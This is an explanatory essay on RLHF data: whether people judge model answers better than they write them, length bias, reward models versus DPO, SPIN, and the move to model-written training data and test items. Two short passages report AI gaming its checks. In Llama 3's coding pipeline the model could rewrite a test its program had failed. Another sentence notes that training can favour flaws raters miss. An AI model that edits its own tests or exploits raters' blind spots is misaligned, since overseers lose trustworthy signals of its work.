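*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that some of the length in models' answers comes from the models' own tendencies. The researchers analysed raters' choices from OpenAI's Reddit and WebGPT projects, among others, and scored each quality of a text from −1 to 1 by how consistently the preferred text had more of it. In the Reddit summaries, raters' choices were most closely associated with matching the post's purpose (0.60) and its level of formality (0.59).

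The researchers then asked models to write summaries that would deserve each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's higher-scoring summaries were almost always longer, which gave length a score of 0.98. Models were much closer to the raters when judging texts than when writing them. The best judge's ranking of what mattered had a correlation of 0.82 with the raters' ranking, compared with only 0.29 for the best writer's. A model may therefore pad its answers more than raters want.

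### Layout and completeness can be real quality

Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and an answer that covers all of a question is better than one that covers only half. Raters who prefer answers with these qualities are not making a mistake.

Some of Compar:IA's results fit this view. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning, but among longer answers it went with only 6% higher odds. This is what we would expect if voters wanted a complete answer and cared much less about length once they had one. Code blocks went with more wins on programming requests and fewer on writing tasks, so voters didn't reward formatting everywhere.

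Other results suggest that first impressions play a part. After controlling for length and language, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3% higher odds when they had asked follow-ups. The association with varied vocabulary, which voters can notice only by reading, changed little. Formatting may matter less to people as they get to know an answer, but Zilinskas and colleagues warn that voters choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

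Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content. Researchers could format the demonstrators' answers like the model's, with headings, lists and bold text, without changing any facts. If raters then no longer preferred the model's answers, presentation must have produced the preference, although raters might still have been right to value the clearer layout.

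### How much of the preference survives

The Reddit summaries provide the most direct estimate of length's effect. At equal length, the larger RLHF model's lead over 50% shrank by roughly a quarter, from about 20 points to 15. If the smaller model also lost five points, its win rate fell from 61% to about 56%, which cut its lead by about half.

A correction of that size would matter more in a close contest. Subtracting the same 0.23 from the log-odds would lower a 56% win rate to just above 50%. If length helped WebGPT or Anthropic's chat model as much as it helped the Reddit summarisers, correcting for it would almost eliminate their narrow leads over paid writers. We can't assume it helped them as much, because the tasks and typical lengths were different. But when researchers made the lengths equal by asking Instruct Davinci for shorter news summaries, the model only tied with the freelancers.

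The length-controlled figure of 65% could be too low if the extra length was mostly useful content, or too high if raters were also swayed by the model's confident tone or missed its errors.

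## Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

Weak writers and extra length explain part of the models' lead, but some of it may come from people being better at judging text than writing it. To illustrate, Thomas Scialom of the Llama 2 team asked the hosts of the Latent Space podcast to spend five seconds thinking up a haiku about language models. He is much better at judging haiku than writing them, so he could annotate data beyond his "own skills at creating them".

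His example combines three claims. The first is that he can recognise a better haiku than he could write. The second is that readers' judgments of which haiku is better vary less than their skill at writing one. The third is that his choices stay reliable even when both haiku are far better than any he could write. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, most people can reject a clumsy haiku but would struggle to say which of two poems by the Japanese master Bashō is better.

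Scialom's example shows only that he has a preference, not that he can recognise quality. The example also favours judging, since five seconds is long enough to read a haiku but hardly long enough to write one.

### Recognising a better text

In the editing test by Stiennon and colleagues, raters preferred the improved version of a summary 85.6% of the time overall. This is about as high as could be expected, because under the rough model of rater noise used earlier, a rater would pick the better summary about 84% of the time even if every edit were a real improvement.

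So people can recognise someone else's modest improvement. But somebody had to write that improvement, so the result is as much evidence of writing skill as of judgement. If the people who notice a fault can usually fix it, the gap between judging and writing is small. Reddit users and SFT models wrote the original summaries that were edited, so the test doesn't show whether people could also have improved the RLHF models' summaries, which raters liked better.

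HealthBench provides stronger evidence of a gap between judging and writing, because doctors could improve answers from models that had outscored them. To do so, they must have noticed things that were wrong or missing. This doesn't prove that they couldn't write answers that good themselves. Doctors who start from a complete draft can spend all their time on its faults, but without a draft they also have to write the routine parts.

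The fiction experiment comes closer to Scialom's claim. The trained writers also served as judges, and they somewhat preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to those by other writers with the same training. But they never compared the model's passages with their own, and there is no independent way to check whether one passage of fiction is better than another.

### Do people agree more when they judge?

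In the final evaluation of the Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. On a separate set of comparisons judged by the researchers, the researchers also agreed with each other 73% of the time, and raters agreed with them 77% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. These figures leave out comparisons where someone had no preference.

The people who wrote the instructions disagreed just as often as the raters, so carelessness alone can't explain the disagreement. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. They may have pointed out things the others had missed, or some may have given in to the others.

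In one difficult example, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for wedding dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. The other mentions only the fear of crying and causing offence. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the narrower one. The researchers considered the broader summary inaccurate because the woman never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. They thought the narrower one missed the point of the post. Raters could notice both problems and still disagree about which was worse.

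A test with majority votes suggests that some disagreement comes from mistakes. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If people disagreed only about pairs so close that everyone was guessing, a majority vote wouldn't help, because three guesses are no better than one. If instead each person independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, agreement should rise from 72% to about 78%, close to the observed 77%. Raters and researchers therefore seem to have shared a standard that each applied imperfectly. The calculation can't show whether that standard was good, since a shared preference for longer summaries would have the same effect.

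None of these figures measures how much people vary when they write, so they can't confirm the Llama 2 team's claim that people vary less when they judge. People also agree more easily when the texts they're judging differ more. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF model, but about 80% of the time when one came from an SFT model and the other from the Reddit user. If the quality of demonstrators' answers varies widely, that alone will make the people who judge them look consistent.

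The results in *Llama 2* follow the same pattern. The table shows how often each of Meta's two reward models gave a higher score to the answer the rater preferred, grouped by how much better the rater said that answer was.

| Rater's verdict on the chosen answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
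| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Raters' choices were consistent enough for a model to learn when they saw a large difference between answers, but the reward models did little better than guessing when raters saw almost none. The table measures how well a model predicts a rater's choice, not how often the rater was right, so a low figure could mean that the rater was guessing, that the reward model had missed something, or both.

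The reward model matched only 63.2% of human choices overall on Meta's own helpfulness data, and close pairs probably explain much of that low figure. Meta's pairs came from variants of the same chat model, which would often have given similar answers. The same reward model matched 75.5% of the choices in OpenAI's summarisation data, so it could predict human choices better than it did on Meta's data.

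Agreement also depends on what raters have to decide. When Meta's raters scored Llama 2's answers for safety, their agreement averaged 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it was only moderate when they judged helpfulness. Raters can more easily agree on whether an answer breaks a written rule than on which of two answers is more useful. Agreement on safety was also higher because Llama 2 rarely broke the rules. Raters agreed less about models that broke them more often.

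### Flaws that judges miss

Raters can agree with each other and still overlook the same mistake. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested how often people find a flaw that the researchers already know about. They had contractors write summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words reveal that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary that places the story in a medieval kingdom sounds right to anyone who misses that detail.

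For the main experiment, a contractor wrote an honest summary of a passage and a second one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, and recorded what the flaw was. Other contractors, who hadn't seen the passage, then listed every problem they found in the second summary. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time.

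The contractors came from a group that could write honest summaries of such passages, yet as judges they missed almost three quarters of the flaws. Other contractors, with no greater skill, had written the flawed summaries. However, these writers were trying to deceive their readers, and ordinary mistakes are probably easier to find. Training on raters' choices can also favour flaws that raters miss, a danger that Wen and colleagues investigated.

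When the contractors also saw eight criticisms written by a language model, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time. They were also more critical of the model's own summaries with this help, finding fault with 78% of them rather than 54% and giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. The contractors weren't just accepting whatever the model told them, since the people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when contractors had help and 73% when they didn't, although some of the extra criticisms were fairly trivial.

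Judging an answer involves searching for problems and then deciding whether each one is real. The search is partly like writing, because the judge has to come up with the criticism, so people can often recognise a flaw that they wouldn't have found by themselves. But raters were no more consistent when asked the narrower question of which of two criticisms was more helpful. They agreed around 75% of the time, the same as when asked which of two summaries was better.

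The team also tested whether models could judge their own work. A model wrote two answers, and the researchers chose one based on either the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer was flawed or how serious its written criticisms were. Both methods gave better answers than no selection, except on tasks the model couldn't do. This gain shows that the model's judgement was better than chance, but not that judging was easier than writing, because a judge that picks the better of two answers only 55% of the time still improves the average answer.

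For summaries, the yes-or-no judgements were more useful than the written criticisms, and this gap remained in larger models. A model could apparently detect that a summary was worse without being able to explain why, much as Scialom can prefer one haiku without giving a reason. The model may sometimes rely on cues other than quality. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a particular contractor's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws.

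### When checking takes less work

Some tasks are easier to check than to do. You can check a route through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find the route, you have to choose correctly at every junction.

Saunders and colleagues used a logic puzzle with the same property. The solver has to make each of several variables true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Nine variables can be set in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and thirty in more than a billion. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, and a single broken condition is enough to reject it. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly belong to a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly.

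Other tasks have no such shortcut. Checking the sum of two six-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A judge has to read the whole article to find out whether a summary leaves out something important, and that reading is a large part of the work of writing one. WebGPT's contractors took only a third less time to compare two answers than to write one.

Some answers are hard to check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. To judge the answer, you may have to settle complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

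Anyone can count the syllables in a haiku, but there is no procedure for deciding whether its image is original or its last line works.

### Removing the judge's advantage

If good judgement is simpler to learn than good writing, the difference should affect how well models learn from raters' choices. RLHF passes those choices through a reward model, but developers can also train the language model on them directly. A common method of this kind, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the reward model's loss but calculates an answer's score from the language model's own probabilities:

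score(y) = β log [P(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x)]

An answer y to a prompt x scores highly if it is more probable under the model being trained than under the SFT model. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why the route through a reward model often works better. In theory it has no advantage, because a reward model learns about raters only from their choices and can't add information about what they like. The researchers prove that both routes lead to the same final model if training is perfect and the two models can represent exactly the same ways of scoring answers.

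In practice, the reward-model route did better. Both routes used the same choices from OpenAI's Reddit summarisation project, the same starting model and the same training algorithm. For the reward-model route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the language model to prefer the top summary to the bottom one. GPT-4o then compared each route's summaries with human-written ones. The reward-model route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the lead stayed about the same when the team used only part of the data. A reward model could even improve a language model that had already learned from the same choices through DPO.

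The team's explanation is that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, and that neural networks can learn a simpler rule from fewer examples. The reward model first learns to judge summaries, and further training then only has to find writing that the reward model scores highly. In support, the team found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one that matched the language model's size.

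The researchers also tried to remove the advantage by having the models write summaries of only two words. With so little to plan, writing should be about as easy as judging. The reward-model method was now ahead by about one point at most.

Another experiment replaced the judge's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure that roughly counts how many words of the human-written reference text appear in the summary in the same order. To apply this rule exactly, a judge must know the reference text for every post, and a writer who knew that text could copy it. Training with a reward model had no advantage here either. More DPO training still raised the score slightly, so the models hadn't reached the maximum.

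The explanation predicts both results, but they could have other causes. A two-word summary leaves little room for one answer to be better than another. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model didn't have the reference text for a new post, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help.

The study is good evidence that a model can learn more from the same choices by learning to judge first. It doesn't show that people judge better than they write, because both methods used identical choices. It also doesn't compare learning from choices with learning from equally expensive demonstrations.

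### Why a win over a demonstrator isn't proof

To test whether people can recognise better answers than they can write, we have to compare both abilities in the same person. When a rater prefers a model's answer to a demonstrator's, the writer and the judge are different people, and the rater may simply be the better writer. The model's answer may also have won because it had fewer slips, drew on knowledge from pretraining, or was the best of several attempts, as picked by a reward model. In each case, the rater could prefer the model's answer even if they could have written one just as good.

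People can also write better answers than they usually do. Suppose a demonstrator writes two drafts and submits the better one. If the demonstrator and the rater both judged perfectly, the best-of-n formula implies that this draft would beat a single draft by the same person 67% of the time. If each picked the better of two texts only 84% of the time, it would still win about 58% of the time. WebGPT won 56% of comparisons with its demonstrators, so writing a second draft might have improved their answers by about as much as the model's lead.

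### The missing test

A few studies have parts of the design needed to answer this question. The comparison of freelancers with Instruct Davinci included a rater who had also written summaries, but one person is too few to settle it.

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), models often did better than people at producing text and images, but worse at choosing between possible outputs and at answering questions about what they had produced. This supports the idea that people are stronger at judging than at producing, at least relative to the models of 2023. The comparison doesn't measure how much better a person is at judging answers than at writing them.

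In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), participants read a story, wrote their own feedback for the author, and then evaluated a model's feedback. The researchers had introduced problems into some of the stories, and three people judged each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The study would have been close to the missing test if participants had also compared their own feedback with the model's without being able to tell which was which.

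A full test could start with several hundred questions whose answers specialists can check. Participants would write answers with enough time to revise them, and a model would answer the same questions. Some weeks later, when participants had forgotten their exact wording, they would compare unlabelled pairs, some containing their own answer and the model's, and others containing two answers by the model. The researchers would format all the answers the same way and ask participants whether they recognised their own, because people may favour familiar work. Specialists would decide which answer in each pair was more accurate and complete, without knowing who had written each one or which one the participant had chosen.

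To test whether people recognise better answers than they write, the researchers would look at the questions where the specialists preferred the model's answer to the participant's. Participants who also chose the model's answer on well over half of these questions would have recognised better answers than their own. The researchers could then pay them to try again with more time, to see whether they could have written answers that good.

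Testing whether people judge more consistently than they write requires measuring both on the same scale. The specialists could score every participant's answer to a question. Each participant would then pick the best of a few other participants' answers, drawn at random. If the scores of the picked answers varied less than the scores of all the answers, people would be more consistent at judging than at writing. The choices would have to include weak answers, because picks from a uniformly good set would vary little even if people chose carelessly.

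The pairs in which both of the model's answers were better than the participant's would show whether people can reliably judge writing above their own level. Even a random pick from these pairs would be better than the participant's own answer, so only the share of correct picks matters. About 100 such pairs would be enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing. If accuracy stayed well above 50% as the answers improved, raters could keep improving a model that already wrote better than they did. If it fell to 50%, their choices would contain no information about quality, and below 50%, training on them would make the model's answers worse.

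## How the finding changed training data

Developers changed how they make training data without waiting for a test like this. When Meta began Llama 3, it needed a chat model to start RLHF from. Thomas Scialom told Latent Space that his team could have paid people to write demonstrations again, but expected them to be worse than Llama 2's answers. So the team trained Llama 3 on Llama 2's answers to the prompts. Scialom said Llama 3's post-training used almost no human-written answers.

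### What went into Llama 3

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the main sources of its supervised fine-tuning data as answers selected by a reward model, other model-written examples for particular skills, and "small amounts of human-curated data". To produce the selected answers, annotators supplied prompts, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each, and the reward model picked the best.

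The team gives no overall share for human-written answers, but it breaks down the SFT data for languages other than English. Linguists and native speakers contributed 2.4%, mostly open-ended prompts. Another 44.2% came from existing datasets for other tasks, including exam questions and translated texts, which the team turned into conversations. People must have written much of that material. Scialom's claim of "almost" none therefore seems right for answers that Meta paid people to write for Llama 3, but not for all the human text in its SFT data.

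People did more of their writing by editing model answers. After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could improve it themselves or tell the model what to change. This gave some prompts three answers, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen, rejected. Each edit adds two comparisons because the edited answer ranks above both of the others. Scialom described editing as a remedy for cases where both answers are very bad, such as two programs that don't work. In the written account, editing is a general step, and annotators are encouraged to improve whichever answer they preferred.

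Editing lets people add material missing from both answers, but always ranking the edited answer above the originals is right only if every edit is an improvement. Raters in OpenAI's summarisation project usually, but not always, preferred the edited version.

The team also stopped training on closely matched answers, keeping only pairs in which the annotator had marked the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". This makes sense because Llama 2's reward models had done little better than chance on the closest pairs.

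The smaller Llama 3 models improved a lot at programming when trained on a larger model's answers, but the largest model didn't improve when trained on its own answers and sometimes got worse. The SFT loss may explain this, because its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the training data. If a model samples many answers at temperature 1 and trains on all of them, its probabilities already match except for chance variation in the sample, which training may reinforce.

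To learn something new, the model needs someone or something to select or correct its answers. For programming, Meta's team ran the model's code through automatic checks, including tests the model wrote, and had the model revise any code that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. The model could also rewrite a test that its program had failed, so passing didn't guarantee the program was right.

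### Who writes, edits and chooses now

Lin and colleagues describe a similar division of work at Baichuan. For each prompt, the company's three best models produce five answers. Automatic judges then score them, and the team drops prompts whose answers are all good or all about equally good. Annotators rank the remaining answers, score each one and highlight factual or logical errors. If every answer scores poorly, annotators rewrite one, sometimes guided by a model's criticism. For some maths and reasoning problems with known answers, the team found the automatic judge good enough to use without annotators.

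In other projects, people don't write any part of the answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons between answers that 17 models gave to prompts ordinary users had typed into chatbots. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions chose between the answers, and three to five of them judged each pair. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. They could search the web but not use a language model, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

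| Project | Prompts | Answers | Edits | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 2023 | Annotators | Demonstrators for SFT, models for comparisons | Managers corrected small mistakes in demonstrations | Annotators |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Annotators and models | Almost all by models | Annotators, or the model on their instructions | Annotators for comparisons, a reward model for SFT |
| Baichuan, 2024 | Users, existing datasets and models | Models, plus published texts for expert or creative tasks | Annotators, with criticism from models | Annotators, after models had screened the answers |
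| HelpSteer3, 2025 | Chatbot users | 17 models | None | Annotators, including specialists |

The old approach used about 10,000 good demonstrations and 100,000 comparisons. After the release of Llama 3.1, the newsletter Interconnects called its details out of date. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert writes that model-written answers have "largely won" as SFT data, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. He dates the change to GPT-4-class models, since Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 weren't reliable enough. This seems to conflict with Scialom's account, in which Llama 2 was already a better source of answers than paid writers. Both may be right, because giving a new model its first chat training is much less demanding than producing all its later examples.

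The evidence is more mixed for choices between answers. Lambert estimates that one human choice costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a model's choice costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that human and model choices work about equally well as training data, but leading companies still treat human choices as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep hiring human specialists although they have the strongest models. This hiring shows that the companies expect human judgement to be worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much that judgement improves their models.

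Lambert's rule of thumb is that human choices are noisier than models' choices but less biased. Buying more judgements from a single model doesn't remove its bias, so model judgements can't fully replace human ones. Human choices are still biased, though, because raters share a liking for length and confident language that can strongly affect results.

People also write scoring criteria, which models then apply. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its answers and to choose between pairs of answers. Newer methods give each prompt its own checklist, much like those doctors wrote for HealthBench. One of Lambert's example prompts is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and its first criterion is that the answer contains exactly five. Training then rewards the model for meeting the criteria,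 even though no program could check the whole answer.

Some recent training methods leave even less of the routine work to people. In on-policy distillation, a model writes an answer and a second model, the teacher, evaluates each token. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were both trained with forms of distillation. To train its coding model Composer 2.5, Cursor had a model search its own attempts for common bugs and insert hints where it found them, then trained it to do as well without the hints. According to Lambert, developers still buy human choices between answers, but otherwise want people mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

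### Does a better answer make a better training example?

Raters might prefer an answer that teaches a model very little. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) tested how well different answers teach by fine-tuning two small chat models on the same questions, with either the dataset's human-written answers or new ones by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. Most of the training sets had 1,000 examples, but the two for programming had fewer. The table shows how many test questions each model got right after training.

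| Task | Mistral, human answers | Mistral, GPT-4 answers | Llama 2, human answers | Llama 2, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 43.4% | 59.7% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Algebra | 20.6% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 68.0% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

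GPT-4's answers were better training data than human-written ones in all ten comparisons, and Claude's were better in nine of ten, though some of the differences for Llama 2 were tiny. Mistral solved 41.3% of the grade-school maths problems before this training, and training on 1,000 human-written solutions raised that by only about two points. Training on human-written algebra solutions lowered its grade-school score to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's algebra solutions raised it to 55.3%.

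The extra steps in GPT-4's answers don't seem to fully explain their advantage as training data. GPT-4's algebra answers averaged about 327 tokens, compared with 162 for the human ones. But when Ren and colleagues asked for still more detailed answers, of about 452 tokens, Mistral's accuracy fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

They propose that models learn more easily from text that is already familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is the SFT loss per token turned back into a number of choices:

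perplexity = exp(loss / number of tokens)

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Human answers were much less predictable to both small models than answers by any of the language models, even before training.

To test whether familiarity matters in itself, the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then compared training on the more and less predictable wordings. The less predictable wording gave worse results in all 12 comparisons. With GPT-4's answers, Mistral's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.7% on grade-school maths and from 30.3% to 23.1% on algebra. Those drops equal about a third of GPT-4's advantage over the human answers in grade-school maths and about three quarters in algebra. Familiar wording seems to matter a great deal, although some paraphrases may have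 been less clear than the originals.

Another of their experiments resembles the editing in Llama 3's training. Mistral answered each question, and GPT-4 corrected the mistakes while changing as little as possible. Mistral learned about as much from these corrected answers as from GPT-4's own. It scored slightly lower on grade-school maths (56.2%) but higher on algebra (31.4%) and HumanEval (40.9%), even though the corrected answers were shorter. An editor can thus add what a model's answer lacks and leave the rest in wording that is easy for the model to learn.

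Training text that is familiar to the model also needs to be correct, including in its reasoning. On the common-sense questions, Mistral scored only 58.6% after training on its own answers, compared with 68.0% after training on human explanations. The researchers had kept only the answers in which Mistral chose the correct option, but many of them contained poor reasoning.

These tasks all have right answers, and nobody asked raters which solutions they preferred. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) studied longer answers to questions about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in an answer by a small Llama model, and the same model rewrote the parts they disliked. Marking up two answers and choosing the better one took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than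 just choosing.

The rewritten answers were not useful as ordinary SFT examples. In human comparisons, a model fine-tuned on them was rated 1377, compared with 1383 for the original model. But when the researchers then trained the model to prefer each improved version to the version before it, its rating rose to 1634. A model trained on ordinary choices between two answers reached 1465. By the usual rating formula, the model trained on improvements would beat this model about 73% of the time, although the margin of error on the gap between them almost reaches zero.

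One reason may be that most of a rewritten answer was already in the original. SFT therefore trains almost entirely on words the model would have written anyway, while a comparison concentrates on the changes. There were also only 277 annotated answers, which is very few for SFT. So an answer that is clearly better than the original can be a poor example to imitate but still be useful as the winner of a comparison.

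Human writing can still be useful as SFT data. In the fiction study, fine-tuning GPT-4o on acclaimed authors' books roughly doubled how often trained writers preferred its prose to human competitors' prose. The books were much better than what the model wrote before fine-tuning, and their style was one it couldn't produce on request. The case for model-written examples is strongest when the human alternative is a terse solution or a hurried answer.

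### When the human answer always wins

Some researchers have tried to get more out of demonstrations without collecting new choices between answers. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). A model that has been through SFT writes its own answers to the prompts in its training data, and a new version learns to prefer the dataset's answers to those. The new version then writes the answers for the next round.

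As *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) points out, this is the DPO loss with the winner decided in advance. If y is the dataset's answer to a prompt and y′ is the old model's, training pushes down

loss = −log σ(β log [P_new(y) / P_old(y)] − β log [P_new(y′) / P_old(y′)])

In SPIN's first test, a model with 7 billion parameters improved its average benchmark score from 58.14 to 63.16 over several rounds, whereas more SFT on the same kind of data brought little or no improvement. But the data came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT had generated. Although Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human, the small model was learning to tell its own writing from a stronger model's. The dataset's answer was therefore usually better, as SPIN requires.

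Even then, the dataset's answer wasn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer is that no current data is available but that buses have historically been the most popular. The small model's answer is that 55% use cars. That figure looks made up, but the model is probably right that driving is more common, as it is in most British cities. SPIN trains the model toward the answer about buses and away from its own.

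With real demonstrations, such mistakes could be common. If SPIN had used the pairs of summaries from OpenAI's largest SFT model and the Reddit posters, it would have picked the summary raters liked less about 43% of the time. In Anthropic's chat test, it would have trained the model to prefer the answer from the writer who admitted not knowing exactly how fracking works.

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. Successful training would therefore improve a model that is worse than its data, but remove the advantage of one that is already better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly describes SPIN as a way to recover a policy at the level of the demonstrations.

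Problems also arise when the model's answer and the dataset's are equally good. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) gives the example of two spreadsheet formulas, SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, which return the same result. SPIN penalises the model for writing whichever one isn't in the dataset. FormulaSPIN runs the formulas to separate real errors from differences in style.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) considers what happens when the model's answer is identical to the dataset's. The two terms in the loss then cancel, so the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does, and the model learns nothing from that pair. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can also go down while both answers become less probable, as long as the probability of the model's own answer falls more. Meta's team guarded against this problem in Llama 3 by adding a small SFT term for the chosen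 answer to its DPO loss.

### Inherited habits and narrower writing

A model trained on another model's answers also learns that model's habits. In the early rounds of Llama 3's training, Meta's team found too many emojis and exclamation marks in its data, and an overly apologetic tone. The team removed or rewrote examples and limited how many contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". A search can easily find habits like these, but a factual error that the older model states confidently is much harder to spot.

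Automatic filters can also cause problems. When Meta's team kept only code examples that an earlier Llama 3 had given full marks, the new model did worse on benchmarks. The filter had mostly removed the hardest prompts, because the model tended to answer those badly. The team recovered the loss by revising the answers to some of the most difficult prompts until they passed. The team also scored quality in two ways, with a reward model and with ratings by Llama 3. The two scores often differed, so the team kept an example if either score was high.

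Model-written answers are also less varied. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) measured the perplexity of human and ChatGPT answers with a small, older model. ChatGPT's answers clustered at low values, while many of the human answers were far less predictable. Mistakes and clumsy writing account for some of that unpredictability, but unusual facts and original phrasing also have high perplexity. Model-written answers were easier to learn from in Ren and colleagues' experiments because they were predictable, and they are predictable partly because they contain little new to learn.

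Training models on their own output over many generations could lead to model collapse, in which they lose rare facts and styles and reinforce small errors. Lambert considers the danger manageable because it mostly affects models trained on unfiltered, repetitive text from a single source. Developers can largely avoid it by mixing in human text, using output from several models, and removing duplicates and poor answers.

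For similar reasons, Meta's team mostly avoided machine translation when preparing data in other languages, though it made an exception for simple maths problems. It didn't want stilted wording or a model that only knew tasks rooted in English-speaking culture. Native speakers can supply the questions people in their country ask, which are missing from translated English data.

### Test questions that researchers liked but models found easy

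Developers also use models to write test questions for other models. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, examined this practice using two reading tests made by people. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the fire also destroys the guitar. The model is asked whether the man could play his guitar after the fire, and should answer yes for the first passage and no for the second.

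The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for the same kinds of passages. This took a lot of human work. Only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions from an early prompt were valid, and many rounds of revision and automatic filtering raised the share to 72.8%. For DROP, the share of valid questions rose from 25% to 88.7%.

Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students then compared the human and model-written items without being told which was which, and chose the ones that better met the test's specification. In most categories they preferred the model's items, but by very small margins. For CondaQA questions, the model's items won 11 comparisons and lost 10, with 10 ties. For DROP edits that add a reasoning step, the human-written items won 11 to 6.

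Gill and colleagues also report much larger leads for the model, such as 53% to 20% on CondaQA questions, after leaving out model-written items that the annotator or one of the authors considered invalid. That comparison favours the model because it removes the model's bad items but not the bad human-written ones. Overall, these experts seem to have found the model's items about as good as the human ones.

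Even so, the model-written items were easier. Five language models answered both versions, with invalid model-written items removed. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the model-written questions. GPT-4o, for example, scored 84.8 on these and 61.7 on the human-written ones. On CondaQA, the difference in accuracy ranged from almost zero for Llama 3.3 to 14 points for GPT-4o.

The model-written version of CondaQA also changed which model ranked first. The strictest score counts a question only if a model answers it correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. By this measure, Llama 3.3 ranked first on the human-written questions, with 51.2%, but last on the model-written ones, with 36.4%, where o3-mini ranked first. Judging from the percentages, each set had only about 44 questions, so the exact order is uncertain, but a developer who relied on the model-written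 test could have picked a different model.

The annotators judged how closely each item followed the written guidelines, and GPT-4 Turbo followed them more strictly than the human writers did. The human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely and sometimes added flourishes, which looked like small faults when compared with a tidier item. Their CondaQA questions were also longer. Gill and colleagues suspect that this variety made the human-written questions somewhat harder, but the guidelines didn't ask for it, so the annotators had no reason to reward it. The filters that made the generated questions valid may also have made them simpler.
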